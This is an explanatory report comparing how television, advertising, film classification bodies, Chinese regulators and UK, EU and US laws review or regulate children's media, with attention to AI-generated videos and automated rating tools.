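| 1.15 | Offensive language | Keep it out of younger children's programmes except in the most exceptional circumstances |
| 1.28 and 1.29 | Under-eighteens who take part in programmes | Look after their welfare and dignity, and cause them no unjustified distress |

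For general programmes shown before 9 pm, rules 1.12 and 1.13 require ordinary rather than strong justification. Rule 2.4, in Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 2*, forbids glamorising dangerous behaviour in a way likely to make others copy it, and it applies to programmes "taken together" as well as singly. Ofcom could therefore object to a run of programmes even if each looked tolerable alone. The same approach would suit assessing a channel with thousands of nearly identical clips.

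American networks check children's programmes through standards and practices departments, whose staff read scripts and storyboards, watch rough cuts and send notes to producers. No statute requires networks to have these departments. The Children's Television Act of 1990 caps advertising in children's programmes at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. When a station applies to renew its licence, the Act also requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider whether the station has served children's educational needs. Neither requirement prohibits showing unsafe behaviour, such as a cartoon family riding without seatbelts.

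Some producers bring in child-development specialists while the story can still change. The makers of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a PBS Kids cartoon descended from *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, work with them when writing episodes, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Ellen Doherty, chief creative officer at Fred Rogers Productions, said each episode has two short stories and a song that repeats the lesson, with music that moves the story along at a controlled speed. In a story about brushing teeth, Daniel speaks to the viewers, then leaves long pauses. For the picnic cartoon, a specialist might object even to the corrective version of the honey scene, since a three-year-old may remember the climbing and forget the telling-off.

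The pictures can then introduce faults that were not in the script. An animator may have drawn a car without seat belts or put a picnic at the edge of a cliff. The producer and commissioning editor watch a rough cut, and a compliance viewer trained in the code later watches the whole finished episode.

Finally, someone has to take responsibility for approving a programme. The BBC guideline *Section 05 Harm and Offence*, in a version archived in 2011 and since replaced, required programme-makers to refer exceptions to its rules on early-evening programmes to a senior editorial figure. Independent producers took them to the commissioning editor. Only the controller of the channel or service could approve the strongest swear words. Whoever approved an exception could expect questions if the decision went wrong.

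Viewers can complain after a programme is broadcast. Complaints about the BBC normally go to the BBC first and then to Ofcom. In *Guidance Notes Section One* (2015), Ofcom says it will judge each case on its facts, so producers have no list of banned images to check against.

All these people can still miss something. Early episodes of *Peppa Pig*, a British cartoon made by experienced animators and shown on mainstream channels, had families driving without seatbelts, the same fault as in the "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song". After viewers complained, the producers put seatbelts on the characters in new episodes and reanimated the car scenes in the old ones. The check before broadcast had failed much as YouTube's did, but here a known company had a valuable character to protect, and it corrected the mistake.

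### Few programmes and a licence to lose

Ofcom doesn't watch children's programmes before broadcast. It holds the broadcaster responsible for whatever goes out, whoever made it, and can fine a licensee or, in a serious case, revoke the licence, though it cannot revoke the licence of the BBC or Channel 4. Its best-known revocations, of Press TV in 2012, CGTN in 2021 and RT in 2022, had nothing to do with children's programmes. A children's channel is much more likely to fear a published ruling against it and the loss of parents' trust. Either would lose the channel far more money than it would spend on employing someone to check programmes before broadcast.

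The number of programmes matters just as much. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, classified 1,315 cinema features in 2025, the most in its 113 years, according to the summary of its annual report. At 50 uploads a day, Jo Jo Funland uploads more videos than that in under four weeks. Feature films are much longer, but a reviewer still has to open, judge and record every short video.

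Broadcasters also work with the same studios repeatedly. If a studio delivers an episode with a careless scene, the editor asks for a fix and reads the next script more carefully. A studio that keeps doing this can lose the series. An anonymous uploader, by contrast, can abandon a channel and open another the same day.

Ofcom's rules would settle quite a lot of the cases in the first section. Rule 1.13 plainly covers the baby eating honey and the children walking in traffic, but not "Conmecticut" or the squiggles on the alphabet train. Section One of the code has no rule on spelling or anatomy. Channels keep such errors off the screen because no commissioning editor would pay for them, so a platform without commissioning editors could adopt the code word for word and still show them.

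In British and American television, the people who stop a scene work for the company that will show it. The FCC has no power to censor programmes, and Ofcom judges them only after broadcast, so the objection that checking before release is censorship is weak there. A stronger objection is that the system favours established companies. Syeda Jaria Hassan, the former Montessori teacher who makes AI videos in Pakistan, would have had little chance of a commission from a British or American children's channel, however good her idea. When a few editors choose everything, they keep out harmful programmes but also many harmless ones by people they have never met.

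### Clearing advertisements from strangers

Television advertising is closer to YouTube's problem, since the adverts come from thousands of companies that the channel doesn't control. Britain's commercial broadcasters check them jointly through Clearcast, a company they set up. An agency sends Clearcast a script, and staff compare it with the UK Code of Broadcast Advertising, ask for evidence of any factual claims, and look at the finished advert before it goes on air. They can also restrict when an advert is shown, for instance by requiring channels to keep a film trailer away from children's programmes. The code has a rule against showing behaviour that would be dangerous for children to copy.

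Clearcast doesn't have the last word. The Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints, has repeatedly ruled against advertisements that Clearcast had passed.

Clearing AI clips the same way would take little viewing time. Many of the clips in the Times test lasted 30 seconds or less, about the length of an advertisement, so a channel that posts 50 of those a day produces at most 25 minutes of film. But an advertiser has already paid for the airtime and will wait for approval, while a video with 400 views can hardly earn enough to pay a reviewer. Advertisers also have to go through a handful of broadcasters that all insist on clearance, whereas an uploader rejected by one platform could go to another.

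### Age ratings by distributors and software

Film classification has gone furthest in letting companies rate their own films, and regulators have published figures on how well this works.

In Britain, the BBFC (2019) announced a pilot in which Netflix would learn to produce ratings that matched the BBFC's guidelines, and the BBFC would regularly check the results. Advanced Television's *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content* describes how Netflix staff watched the whole catalogue and tagged sex scenes, violence and foul language, and an algorithm turned the tags into a rating. Amazon's Prime Video began rating its own titles in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot (BBFC, 2025).

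The BBFC used an AI tool to help rate the catalogue of HBO Max, which launched in the UK in March 2026. The tool flags content such as violence, nudity and bad language, and BBFC compliance officers decide the rating. The BBFC rated the entire catalogue in six months and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days, or roughly seven years for one person. Such a large time saving suggests that officers did not watch every title in full, in which case they could have missed scenes that the tool also missed.

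The BBFC's summary of 2025 does not include a miss rate for the tool or an agreement rate for Netflix or Prime Video. An early prototype identified content issues with 80 percent accuracy, according to the BBFC, which expected it to save 60 percent of the time. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that the BBFC tested the later version on its nine content issues before using it. According to the BBFC's summary, 96 percent of parents find the ratings on Netflix helpful, but parents can't tell from a rating whether it is correct. In July 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had not assessed these partnerships, according to Parallel Parliament's *Streaming* (2025).

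The BBFC received £988,856 from the government to turn a scanning tool called Mira into a finished product by the end of September 2026. The BBFC hopes the tool will be used on material ranging from cinema films to social media video.

Australia has published much more. Its law requires films to be rated before they are sold or distributed there, and since 2014 a minister has been able to approve software to rate them. Australian Classification's *Classification tool ratings* defines a classification tool as a questionnaire, program or other interface that a person or an AI uses to classify content. The ratings run from G (general) through PG, M and MA 15+ to R 18+. Children under 15 may see MA 15+ content only with an adult.

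Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes a trial of Netflix's tool. For the first ten months, officials looked for weaknesses and Netflix adjusted the tool. Officials then randomly selected 127 of the 473 titles that the tool had rated in late 2017. Government assessors watched them and made recommendations to the Classification Board, the official ratings body, which decided on the correct ratings. A year later, the Board itself watched 66 randomly chosen titles that the tool had rated in 2018, and Australian Classification published the results in *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019).

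| Result | Pilot, 127 titles | 2018 output, 66 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating as the Board | 117 (92%) | 49 (74%) |
| One level higher | 5 (4%) | 13 (20%) |
| One level lower | 5 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| "Broadly consistent" | 118 (93%) | 59 (89%) |
| Titles the Board rated MA 15+ that the tool rated lower | 4 of 35 | 3 of 9 |

Netflix and the department agreed that a rating one level too high could count as "broadly consistent" if the case was borderline and the accompanying advice described something actually in the film. A rating that was too low never counted. This definition is sensible for protecting children, but it obscures a fall in exact matches from 92 to 74 percent, which is too large to put down to chance. The department suggested that the smaller sample might explain the dip in broadly consistent ratings from 93 to 89 percent. It may, but it can't easily explain the fall in exact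 matches, which might be due to the Board's closer involvement in the second round. Most of the new disagreements were over-cautious ratings, such as a PG for a David Attenborough nature series that the Board considered a G.

The last row, counted from the published lists of titles, is the one relevant to safety. If the tool must catch everything the Board would restrict to over-15s and accompanied children, it missed 7 of 44 titles across the two samples, or 16 percent. With so few titles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 29 percent. The headline figure looks better because most titles are far from that threshold, and software can agree with the Board on all of them without being good at the hard cases.

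Most of the Board's corrections had nothing to do with safety. It revoked 53 of the 66 decisions from 2018, 36 of them only because it wanted different wording in the advice to viewers. Netflix's *Submission* to a 2024 government review complains about this, citing a case where the Board changed "Coarse language, nudity" to "Coarse language and nudity". Netflix argues for a system that depends mainly on complaints, as Australian broadcasting does, and notes that less than 1 percent of its ratings drew complaints. But few people complain about ratings, and the Board's random samples included ratings that were too low but that no viewer had reported.

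Checking has not kept up with the number of ratings. The Classification Board's annual report for 2024–25 records 2,237 ratings from the Netflix tool, up from 1,252 the year before, while the number that the Board checked thoroughly fell from 54 to 46. Amazon's tool, approved in September 2024, produced 3,907 ratings, of which the Board thoroughly checked 22. The Board revoked seven of those, four because the rating was too low. The Board picks titles it already doubts, so the share it revoked can't be used to estimate the error rate among the ratings it didn't check thoroughly.

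The same report describes a rating system that handles a volume closer to YouTube's. Developers of phone and online games answer a questionnaire about their own game, and software run by the International Age Rating Coalition turns the answers into a rating. The software issued 394,619 ratings for Australia in 2024–25. Officials checked about 4,600, concentrating on risky types such as shooting games and simulated gambling, and raised 1,892 of them. They did not check the other 99 percent, so those ratings rest on the developers' answers. A careless developer can give a wrong answer in good faith, as can a careless uploader who labels a song educational.

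Even a correct age rating would not cover many of the faults in AI children's videos. The Australian Board considers themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity, none of which obviously covers a baby eating honey. The BBFC's nine issues do include dangerous behaviour. Neither body will reject a cartoon for a factual error, such as teaching that green means right.

This arrangement may favour large companies, because few small distributors could afford to build a classification tool. Netflix took more than four months to update its tool when the Board revised its advice list in 2023. Australia responded by letting accredited individuals classify films too, from March 2024. They made 2,958 decisions in 2024–25, more than the Netflix tool did. Small distributors can use them instead of building a tool, but still have to pay someone to watch the film.

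### Services that watch everything

Another approach is to limit the catalogue to what staff can watch. Common Sense Networks, an affiliate of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, opened Sensical in 2021 as a free streaming service for children aged two to ten. Its staff vetted videos before adding them, including videos by online creators whom a television channel would probably never have commissioned.

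One person watching seven hours a day, 220 days a year, could get through 1,540 hours, or about 18,500 five-minute videos. The channel Jo Jo Funland uploads 50 videos a day, or 18,250 a year. If they averaged five minutes, one full-time viewer could just keep up with the channel but would have no time to take notes.

People can watch every video before release as long as the service controls how many it accepts. A service like Sensical can stop taking videos when its reviewers are busy and lose only some variety. YouTube accepts uploads before anyone has reviewed them, so it would need another reviewer for every new channel of this size, and most of those reviewers would spend their time on videos that almost nobody watches. A small, fully reviewed service is at a commercial disadvantage because it has to persuade parents to leave an app with far more nursery rhymes, and advertisers to follow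 them.

### China's licences and campaigns

China requires review before release more widely than any other large country. Television animation needs a distribution licence from the broadcasting authorities, and since 2022 web series, web films and web animation have needed one too. In June 2024 the National Radio and Television Administration began dividing the review of micro-dramas (serials with episodes of a minute or two) by budget. Officials kept the review of larger productions and left those costing under 300,000 yuan (about $40,000) to the platforms.

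Sorting programmes by budget made sense when a bigger budget meant a bigger audience. But an AI-generated drama can be cheap and still reach millions, and sorting by cost alone would tend to leave its review to the platforms, whose reviewers also have the most to check. The censorship objection is serious here, because officials who license a cartoon apply political and moral rules as well as child-safety ones, and a producer can't publish first and argue later. In China, the same office also decides what adults may watch, so supporting the system for keeping children safe means accepting that control too.

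Licensing did not keep altered cartoons off short-video apps, and the authorities have turned to campaigns against videos already online. In early 2026 the broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign against AI-altered videos, including grotesque animations of popular children's characters. *被AI“邪典”投喂的一代* (肆夕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, describes the campaign and the routine enforcement that followed. In July the internet regulator began a four-month campaign against violent parodies of classic characters. According to 肆夕, by August platforms had removed about 400,000 items for violations involving minors since the start of the year, and had muted or banned 1,030 accounts.

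Without knowing how many items are still online, we can't tell from the figure of 400,000 whether children saw fewer of them. The figure also covers every kind of violation involving minors, not just AI cartoons. 肆夕 found that a well-known series about AI-generated fruit having affairs had vanished from the Chinese internet, but that similar stories had returned with fast food as the main characters. Uploaders also evaded keyword checks by changing a character in a name, such as writing Elsa as 爱沙 instead of 爱莎.

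Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, set up simulated teenage accounts on the video apps Douyin and Kwai and used a classifier to judge the videos recommended to them. They ran two of the accounts before and after China's nationwide crackdown in September 2025 on harmful videos involving minors, to compare the recommendations.

| Simulated account | July 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
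|---|---|---|---|
| New account with no history | 14.64% of 4,747 | 2.90% of 5,608 | 3.13% of 1,404 |
| Account that had liked videos and followed creators | 12.92% of 4,080 | 3.14% of 5,063 | 3.90% of 1,308 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the crackdown cut harmful videos by over 75 percent. From July to October, harmful videos fell 80 percent for one account and 76 percent for the other, although by December the second account was only 70 percent below July. Both accounts show a large fall, but it is less certain that the crackdown caused it, because the study took only one measurement beforehand, in the summer holidays, and had no comparison group unaffected by the crackdown.

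Another result in the paper suggests that two accounts are a small sample. A third simulated teenager opened the comments under about 50 harmful videos without liking or posting anything. The next day, harmful videos made up 50.68 percent of its feed, compared with 4.01 percent in October. One account's feed can therefore change more in a few days than the drop that Zhou and colleagues attribute to the crackdown.

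In testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.43 percent of harmless videos, about the same as the share of all videos it flagged in the autumn feeds. Many of the autumn videos it counted as harmful may have been false alarms, so the real fall may have been greater than 75 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also checked which of the harmful videos they had found were still available in late January 2026. On Kwai, 38 percent of those found in June, before the crackdown, remained, compared with 96 percent of those found in October, just after it. The older videos had had longer to disappear, but the gap is so wide that the crackdown probably cleared a backlog, after which deletions became rare. Feeds could still improve if the apps stopped recommending harmful videos that they hadn't deleted.

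The study covered ages 12 to 17 and didn't look at AI cartoons for toddlers. More than half of the harmful videos were sexualised images of minors. The study is decent evidence that a government can quickly change what large apps recommend by threatening them all at once. Such a threat is in effect a licence condition enforced for a few weeks. Campaigns against AI-altered characters may have a similar effect, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

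Chinese apps also have a Youth Mode, which restricts what an account can see and do and is closer to a children's channel. The researchers found no harmful videos among 8,551 in this mode. Only 41.5 percent of the 12- and 13-year-olds they surveyed used it, and 30.6 percent of the 16- and 17-year-olds. Most of those who didn't use it thought it was unnecessary or dull. 肆夕 adds that younger children can often unlock it themselves.

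## What design codes and child-safety laws require

No law in Britain, the European Union or the United States requires an online service to check each children's video before a child can watch it. Lawmakers there regulate the service as a whole, including the data it collects from children, its default settings and the risks its owner must consider in advance. Television codes cover what appears on the screen, but most of the online rules were written with privacy or teenagers on social media in mind.

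The best known of these rules are age-appropriate design codes. They require companies to design with children's interests in mind on any service children are likely to use, even if it wasn't made for them. Such rules remain practical as the number of videos grows, because a company only has to switch off autoplay for children once. But that setting doesn't distinguish a carefully made cartoon from an unsafe video, such as one of a baby eating honey.

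### The UK Children's Code

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the first design code, usually called the Children's Code, after Parliament ordered it to in 2018. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) applies the code to apps, games, streaming services, social media, connected toys and most other online services that under-18s are likely to use. The ICO takes "likely" to mean "more probable than not". The code can also apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. It covers video on demand but not scheduled television.

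Companies have had to follow the code since September 2021. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, but not simply for departing from the code. Both the ICO and the courts must take the code into account. Parliament has since written some of the code's principles into data protection law, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

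The 15 standards cover the best interests of the child, impact assessments, age-appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, the service's own policies, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, location tracking, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys, and tools for exercising data rights. Most limit what a company may do with a child's information. Three are more relevant to reviewing videos and stories.

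Standard 2 requires a data protection impact assessment before launch. The company describes the data it will use, consults parents and children where it can, explains why it needs the data, lists the risks and records how it will reduce them. The risks extend beyond privacy to harmful content, misinformation, excessive screen time and encouragement to take excessive risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead. It must keep the assessment, but publishing it is good practice, not a requirement.

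The assessment covers the service, so a company does it once and repeats it when it significantly changes how it uses data. Adding a story generator that takes children's requests would probably count, but adding 50 videos a day to an existing library would not.

Standard 5, on detrimental use of data, is the part of the code most closely related to content. It bars companies from using children's data in ways that have been shown to harm their wellbeing or that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. The industry codes that the ICO lists as relevant include Ofcom's Broadcasting Code and codes for advertising, the press and games.

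Suppose a video app records that a four-year-old likes songs about cars and uses that record to recommend "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", which shows children walking in traffic. That scene would break Ofcom's Rule 1.13 in a children's programme. The ICO could treat the app's use of the child's data as unfair because it led to a recommendation that goes against an industry code. In its *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*, the ICO says it will not police content, but that companies are responsible for what they recommend to children based on their data.

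The standard regulates cartoons only indirectly, through the use of children's personal data, so it doesn't cover the choice of videos in an app that shows every child the same list. The ICO also says that it is not an expert on children's health and wellbeing. The examples in its leaflet for companies, *Children's code standard 5*, include targeted advertising for gambling, alcohol and films aimed at adults, which are much easier to judge than a misleading alphabet song.

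The same standard applies to autoplay. Britain's chief medical officers have advised companies to take a precautionary approach to addictive features, and the ICO concludes that features that use a child's data to make it hard to stop watching are likely to break the law. Autoplay can lead a toddler from a real nursery rhyme to AI-generated ones, so enforcing this standard could reduce children's exposure to AI-generated videos without anyone having to assess individual videos.

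Standard 6 requires a company to keep its own promises, so if it advertises its content as suitable for a certain age range, it needs systems to make sure that it is. For rules on users' behaviour, the ICO adds that user reports alone are unlikely to be enough where the risks to children are high. That advice is probably sensible for content in apps for toddlers as well.

### The Online Safety Act's children's codes

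The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates content more directly. It applies to services where users can see each other's posts, such as YouTube and TikTok, and to search engines. Ofcom enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its codes on protecting children took effect on 25 July 2025.

A company covered by the Act must first assess whether children are likely to use its service. If they are, it must assess the risks to children, keep a written record and update the assessment before making any significant change. A new service has three months after opening to begin this process, whereas the Children's Code requires its own assessment before launch.

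The Act lists the content that companies must deal with. The most serious group includes pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The next includes bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances. Companies must also consider other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

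Few of the faults in AI children's videos fit this list well. The violent fruit clips on TikTok may fit, since the Act covers realistic serious violence against a fictional creature, though a company could argue that a cartoon carrot isn't realistic. A car song without seatbelts isn't a stunt and doesn't urge anyone to do anything. A baby eating honey might come under the general category if enough parents copied it. "Green means right" almost certainly wouldn't. Ofcom would keep the car song off a children's channel under one code but probably leave it on YouTube under another.

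Ofcom's children's codes expect companies to have moderators who act swiftly on harmful content, but they don't require a check before publication. They also expect services with risky recommendation systems to keep such content out of children's feeds. To do that, a company has to know which users are children, and a two-year-old scrolling on a parent's account appears to the company to be an adult. Lajka described this situation in the Times article on AI videos.

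### European platforms, AI systems and toys

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but exempts small companies. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to meet this duty. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it judges a platform. They recommend a review of the risks to minors, private accounts by default, autoplay switched off, and content recommendations that a child can influence or reset.

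Platforms with more than 45 million users a month in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok, have stricter duties. They must assess the risks they pose to minors every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and undergo an independent compliance audit every year.

The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor everything that users post. European lawmakers adopted that ban to protect expression and privacy and to keep smaller companies in business. No European regulator can therefore require YouTube to watch every video before it is published, as a children's channel does with its programmes, though a platform may choose to do so.

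The EU's AI Act has little to do with the quality of children's media. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. That might cover a talking character that pressed a five-year-old to do something dangerous, but it would not cover a badly drawn alphabet. The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it, with extra time for generators already on the market in August 2026. An app that generates bedtime stories doesn't count as a high-risk system, so its maker is exempt from the heavier duties, such as a risk-management system and technical documentation.

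EU law treats some AI toys as high-risk, mainly where the AI performs a safety function and the toy needs an outside inspection before sale. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply to toys until August 2028. Toy makers already have to assess hazards before selling a toy in the EU, and they must keep the technical file for ten years. A new Toy Safety Regulation, in force since January 2026, will extend the assessment to children's mental health for digital toys, but manufacturers don't have to comply until August 2030. Until then, the maker of an AI teddy bear must show that its eyes aren't a choking hazard, but has to show much less about the safety of the stories it tells. Even the new assessment will cover the toy as a product, because nobody can list in advance everything a generator will produce.

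### COPPA and the Made for Kids label

The main American federal law on children's online services is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers services directed at children under 13, and other services that know a user is under 13. Companies must notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the law, strengthened its rules in 2025, and companies had to comply by April 2026. They now need a written security programme, a written policy on how long they keep data, and separate parental consent for most disclosures to other companies.

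COPPA sets no standard for what children see, so a service that collects no data from them could show them dangerous videos without violating it.

YouTube's Made for Kids label came out of this privacy law. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and the state of New York that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels for advertising without their parents' consent. The settlement required YouTube to let channel owners identify videos directed at children. Creators have had to use the label since November 2019, according to PPC Land (2026), a site covering the advertising industry. YouTube limits data collection on labelled videos and disables comments and some other features.

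Uploaders apply YouTube's Made for Kids label themselves, and they have a financial reason to leave it off because videos without it can carry personalised advertising. PPC Land reports that YouTube told Disney in June 2020 that it had relabelled more than 300 of the company's videos as Made for Kids, and that YouTube was still correcting others in 2022. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle the FTC's claim that its mislabelling had exposed children under 13 to targeted advertising.

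The Disney settlement also requires the company to run a programme for deciding whether its YouTube videos need the label, unless YouTube introduces a reliable way to determine viewers' ages. This is about the closest American law has come to requiring someone to look at individual children's videos. The reviewers have to decide only who a video is for, so they could correctly label the car song as Made for Kids and allow it to be shown to children.

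According to PPC Land, YouTube's staff must approve any advertisement before it runs in YouTube Kids, but videos there may have passed only automated filters. YouTube chose this arrangement, and none of the laws described here requires it.

### State design codes in court

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on the British code, in 2022. It covers for-profit companies above a certain size whose services under-18s are likely to use. The act required these companies to assess how a service's use of data might harm children, and to plan how to reduce the risks, before launching it. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 Californian children could cost a company $25 million.

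NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Netflix, sued over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled twice, most recently in March 2026 in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) separates the duties that courts have blocked for now from those they have not.

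| Duty in the California law | Position after March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks to children and give the reports to the state on request | Blocked; appeals court upheld this in 2024 |
| Enforce the service's own published rules | Blocked; the state did not appeal |
| Avoid using children's data in harmful ways, profiling them by default or using more data than needed | Blocked as too vague |
| Avoid manipulative design ("dark patterns") | Blocked as too vague |
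| Estimate users' ages, or protect everyone as if they were children | Not blocked |
| Start children on the highest privacy settings | Not blocked |
| Write notices that children can understand, and signal when an adult is monitoring them | Not blocked |
| Keep precise location tracking off by default | Not blocked |

The currently blocked duties in California's design code include counterparts of the three British standards most relevant to content. Those standards require companies to assess risks before launch, avoid detrimental uses of children's data and keep their published promises about content.

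Commentators disagree about who won the case. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* declares most of the law dead. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that supported California in court, stresses what survived. Both readings are defensible because the court lifted the injunction on many individual duties but left the most ambitious ones blocked.

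The surviving duties could take effect from 2 April 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), a law firm's alert. Marmor warned that this might change little in practice, because the state had previously agreed to hold off enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge. The March ruling still appears to define the legal position in December 2026, but it concerns a preliminary injunction, and the lower court hasn't yet decided the case itself.

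Maryland's code requires companies to consider the "best interests of children", a phrase the Ninth Circuit found too vague, and NetChoice is suing over the code. Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina have tightened their wording in response to California's legal trouble. Nebraska's law took effect in January 2026, and Vermont's will take effect in January 2027. Marmor reports that NetChoice has also challenged South Carolina's law, despite its tighter wording.

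### The free-speech objection and the reply

California's impact assessment required a company to decide which of its articles, videos or games might harm a child, write that down for the government and plan how to reduce the risk. Often the simplest plan is to remove the material, for adults as well as children. NetChoice argued that this compelled companies to speak and turned them into censors. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil-liberties group with no stake in the industry's profits, makes the same complaint in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*.

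"Harm" can also be interpreted broadly. An attorney general who believed that a cartoon about a child with two mothers was harmful could use the assessment to press a company to drop it. Parents who want AI slop regulated might object to how a later official uses the same power.

Under the First Amendment, if an American law singles out speech because of its topic or message, the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. Laws that apply regardless of what anyone is saying face an easier one. In 2011 the Supreme Court used the strict test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. A law against showing toddlers cartoons of unbelted passengers would face the same strict test.

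Supporters of design codes reply that governments can regulate how a company uses data and builds its product without judging what it shows. Johnson (2026), a lawyer who advises Common Sense Media, makes this argument in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. Common Sense Media supported California in the case. Johnson advises lawmakers to define covered companies by their audience or design features, to avoid undefined terms such as "best interests", and to use age estimation to give children more privacy, because using it to keep them from content raises harder questions. The ACLU of Northern California partly agrees, accepting that privacy rules that ignore content are often constitutional.

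The Ninth Circuit partly agreed with this view in March 2026. NetChoice had argued that the definition of a service "likely to be accessed by children" by itself forces a company to examine its content. The judges noted that a company can meet the definition simply because its own data show many child users, and that the definition could cover ride-hailing or ticketing apps. NetChoice also had to show how the law works across all the businesses it covers, but had concentrated on publishers of content. The judges added that a company can avoid estimating anyone's age by giving all users the children's protections.

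They were stricter about the limits on data use. Companies couldn't tell whether a "materially detrimental" use included one that made a child lose some sleep or hurt the child's feelings. EPIC thinks the legislature could easily fix this by deleting the vague phrases, as "best interests" appears only in exceptions to the rules. That seems right for data minimisation, but the ban on detrimental uses is harder to fix this way because it can't work without some idea of what counts as detrimental.

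Another California law restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld it in September 2025, and Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge again refused to block it for Meta, Google and TikTok. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge reasoned that a personalised feed mirrors the user's own interests and so isn't the company's speech. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Netchoice stories*, objects that the judges relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated.

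In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury made the same distinction between design and content. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, had sued YouTube and Meta, blaming them for an addiction that began in her childhood and worsened her mental health problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages. KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* reports that Google's share was $1.8 million and Meta's $4.2 million, and that the jury also found the companies had failed to warn users.

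Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, reports that the judge held that Section 230 does not cover design choices, and that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content. YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but thousands of similar cases are waiting, which gives YouTube a reason to change its autoplay even if Kaley's award is overturned.

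The reply is convincing for defaults, location tracking and data collection. It is weaker for feeds and autoplay, because autoplay holds a child's attention only if the next video appeals to the child, and a jury may find it hard to disregard that video's content. It helps little with the faults in AI-generated children's videos, because nobody can tell that a video shows a baby eating honey, or that a song teaches the wrong meaning of a green light, without examining the content. American governments can therefore slow the delivery of such videos but will struggle to require anyone to find them. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so YouTube is free to reject any video it likes.

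### One story app, launched in London and Los Angeles

Imagine a company whose app makes up bedtime stories for five-year-olds. A child says a name and a favourite animal, a model writes a story about them, and the app illustrates it and reads it aloud. Children can't share stories with one another. The company launches in both cities on the same day.

| Subject | London | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
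| Risks before launch | Impact assessment covering the Children's Code, including harmful content | Privacy risk assessment, if the company is large enough for California's privacy law |
| Parents | Full privacy notice, plus spoken prompts for the child | Notice to parents and proof of their consent |
| Handling of data | Record of data uses and a contract with the company supplying the model | Written security programme, retention policy and assurances from suppliers |
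| Content | Evidence that systems support any claim of suitability for an age group | Evidence supporting any safety claim in its advertising |

Because the children are so young, the London notice has to suit parents. If a child tries to weaken a privacy setting, the app should play an audio or video message telling the child to leave it alone or fetch an adult. The company should be able to show that it consulted parents or explain why it didn't. If it relies on consent to use the data of children under 13, that consent has to come from a parent.

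In Los Angeles, the child's recorded voice counts as personal information under COPPA. The company doesn't need parental consent for the recording if it uses the voice only to carry out the request and deletes it at once. It does need separate parental consent if the model's supplier wants to keep the children's requests to train its next model. Since January 2026, California's privacy regulations have also treated data known to come from children under 16 as sensitive, which triggers the risk assessment in the table. That assessment is about privacy, and the courts have blocked the broader assessment in the state's design code.

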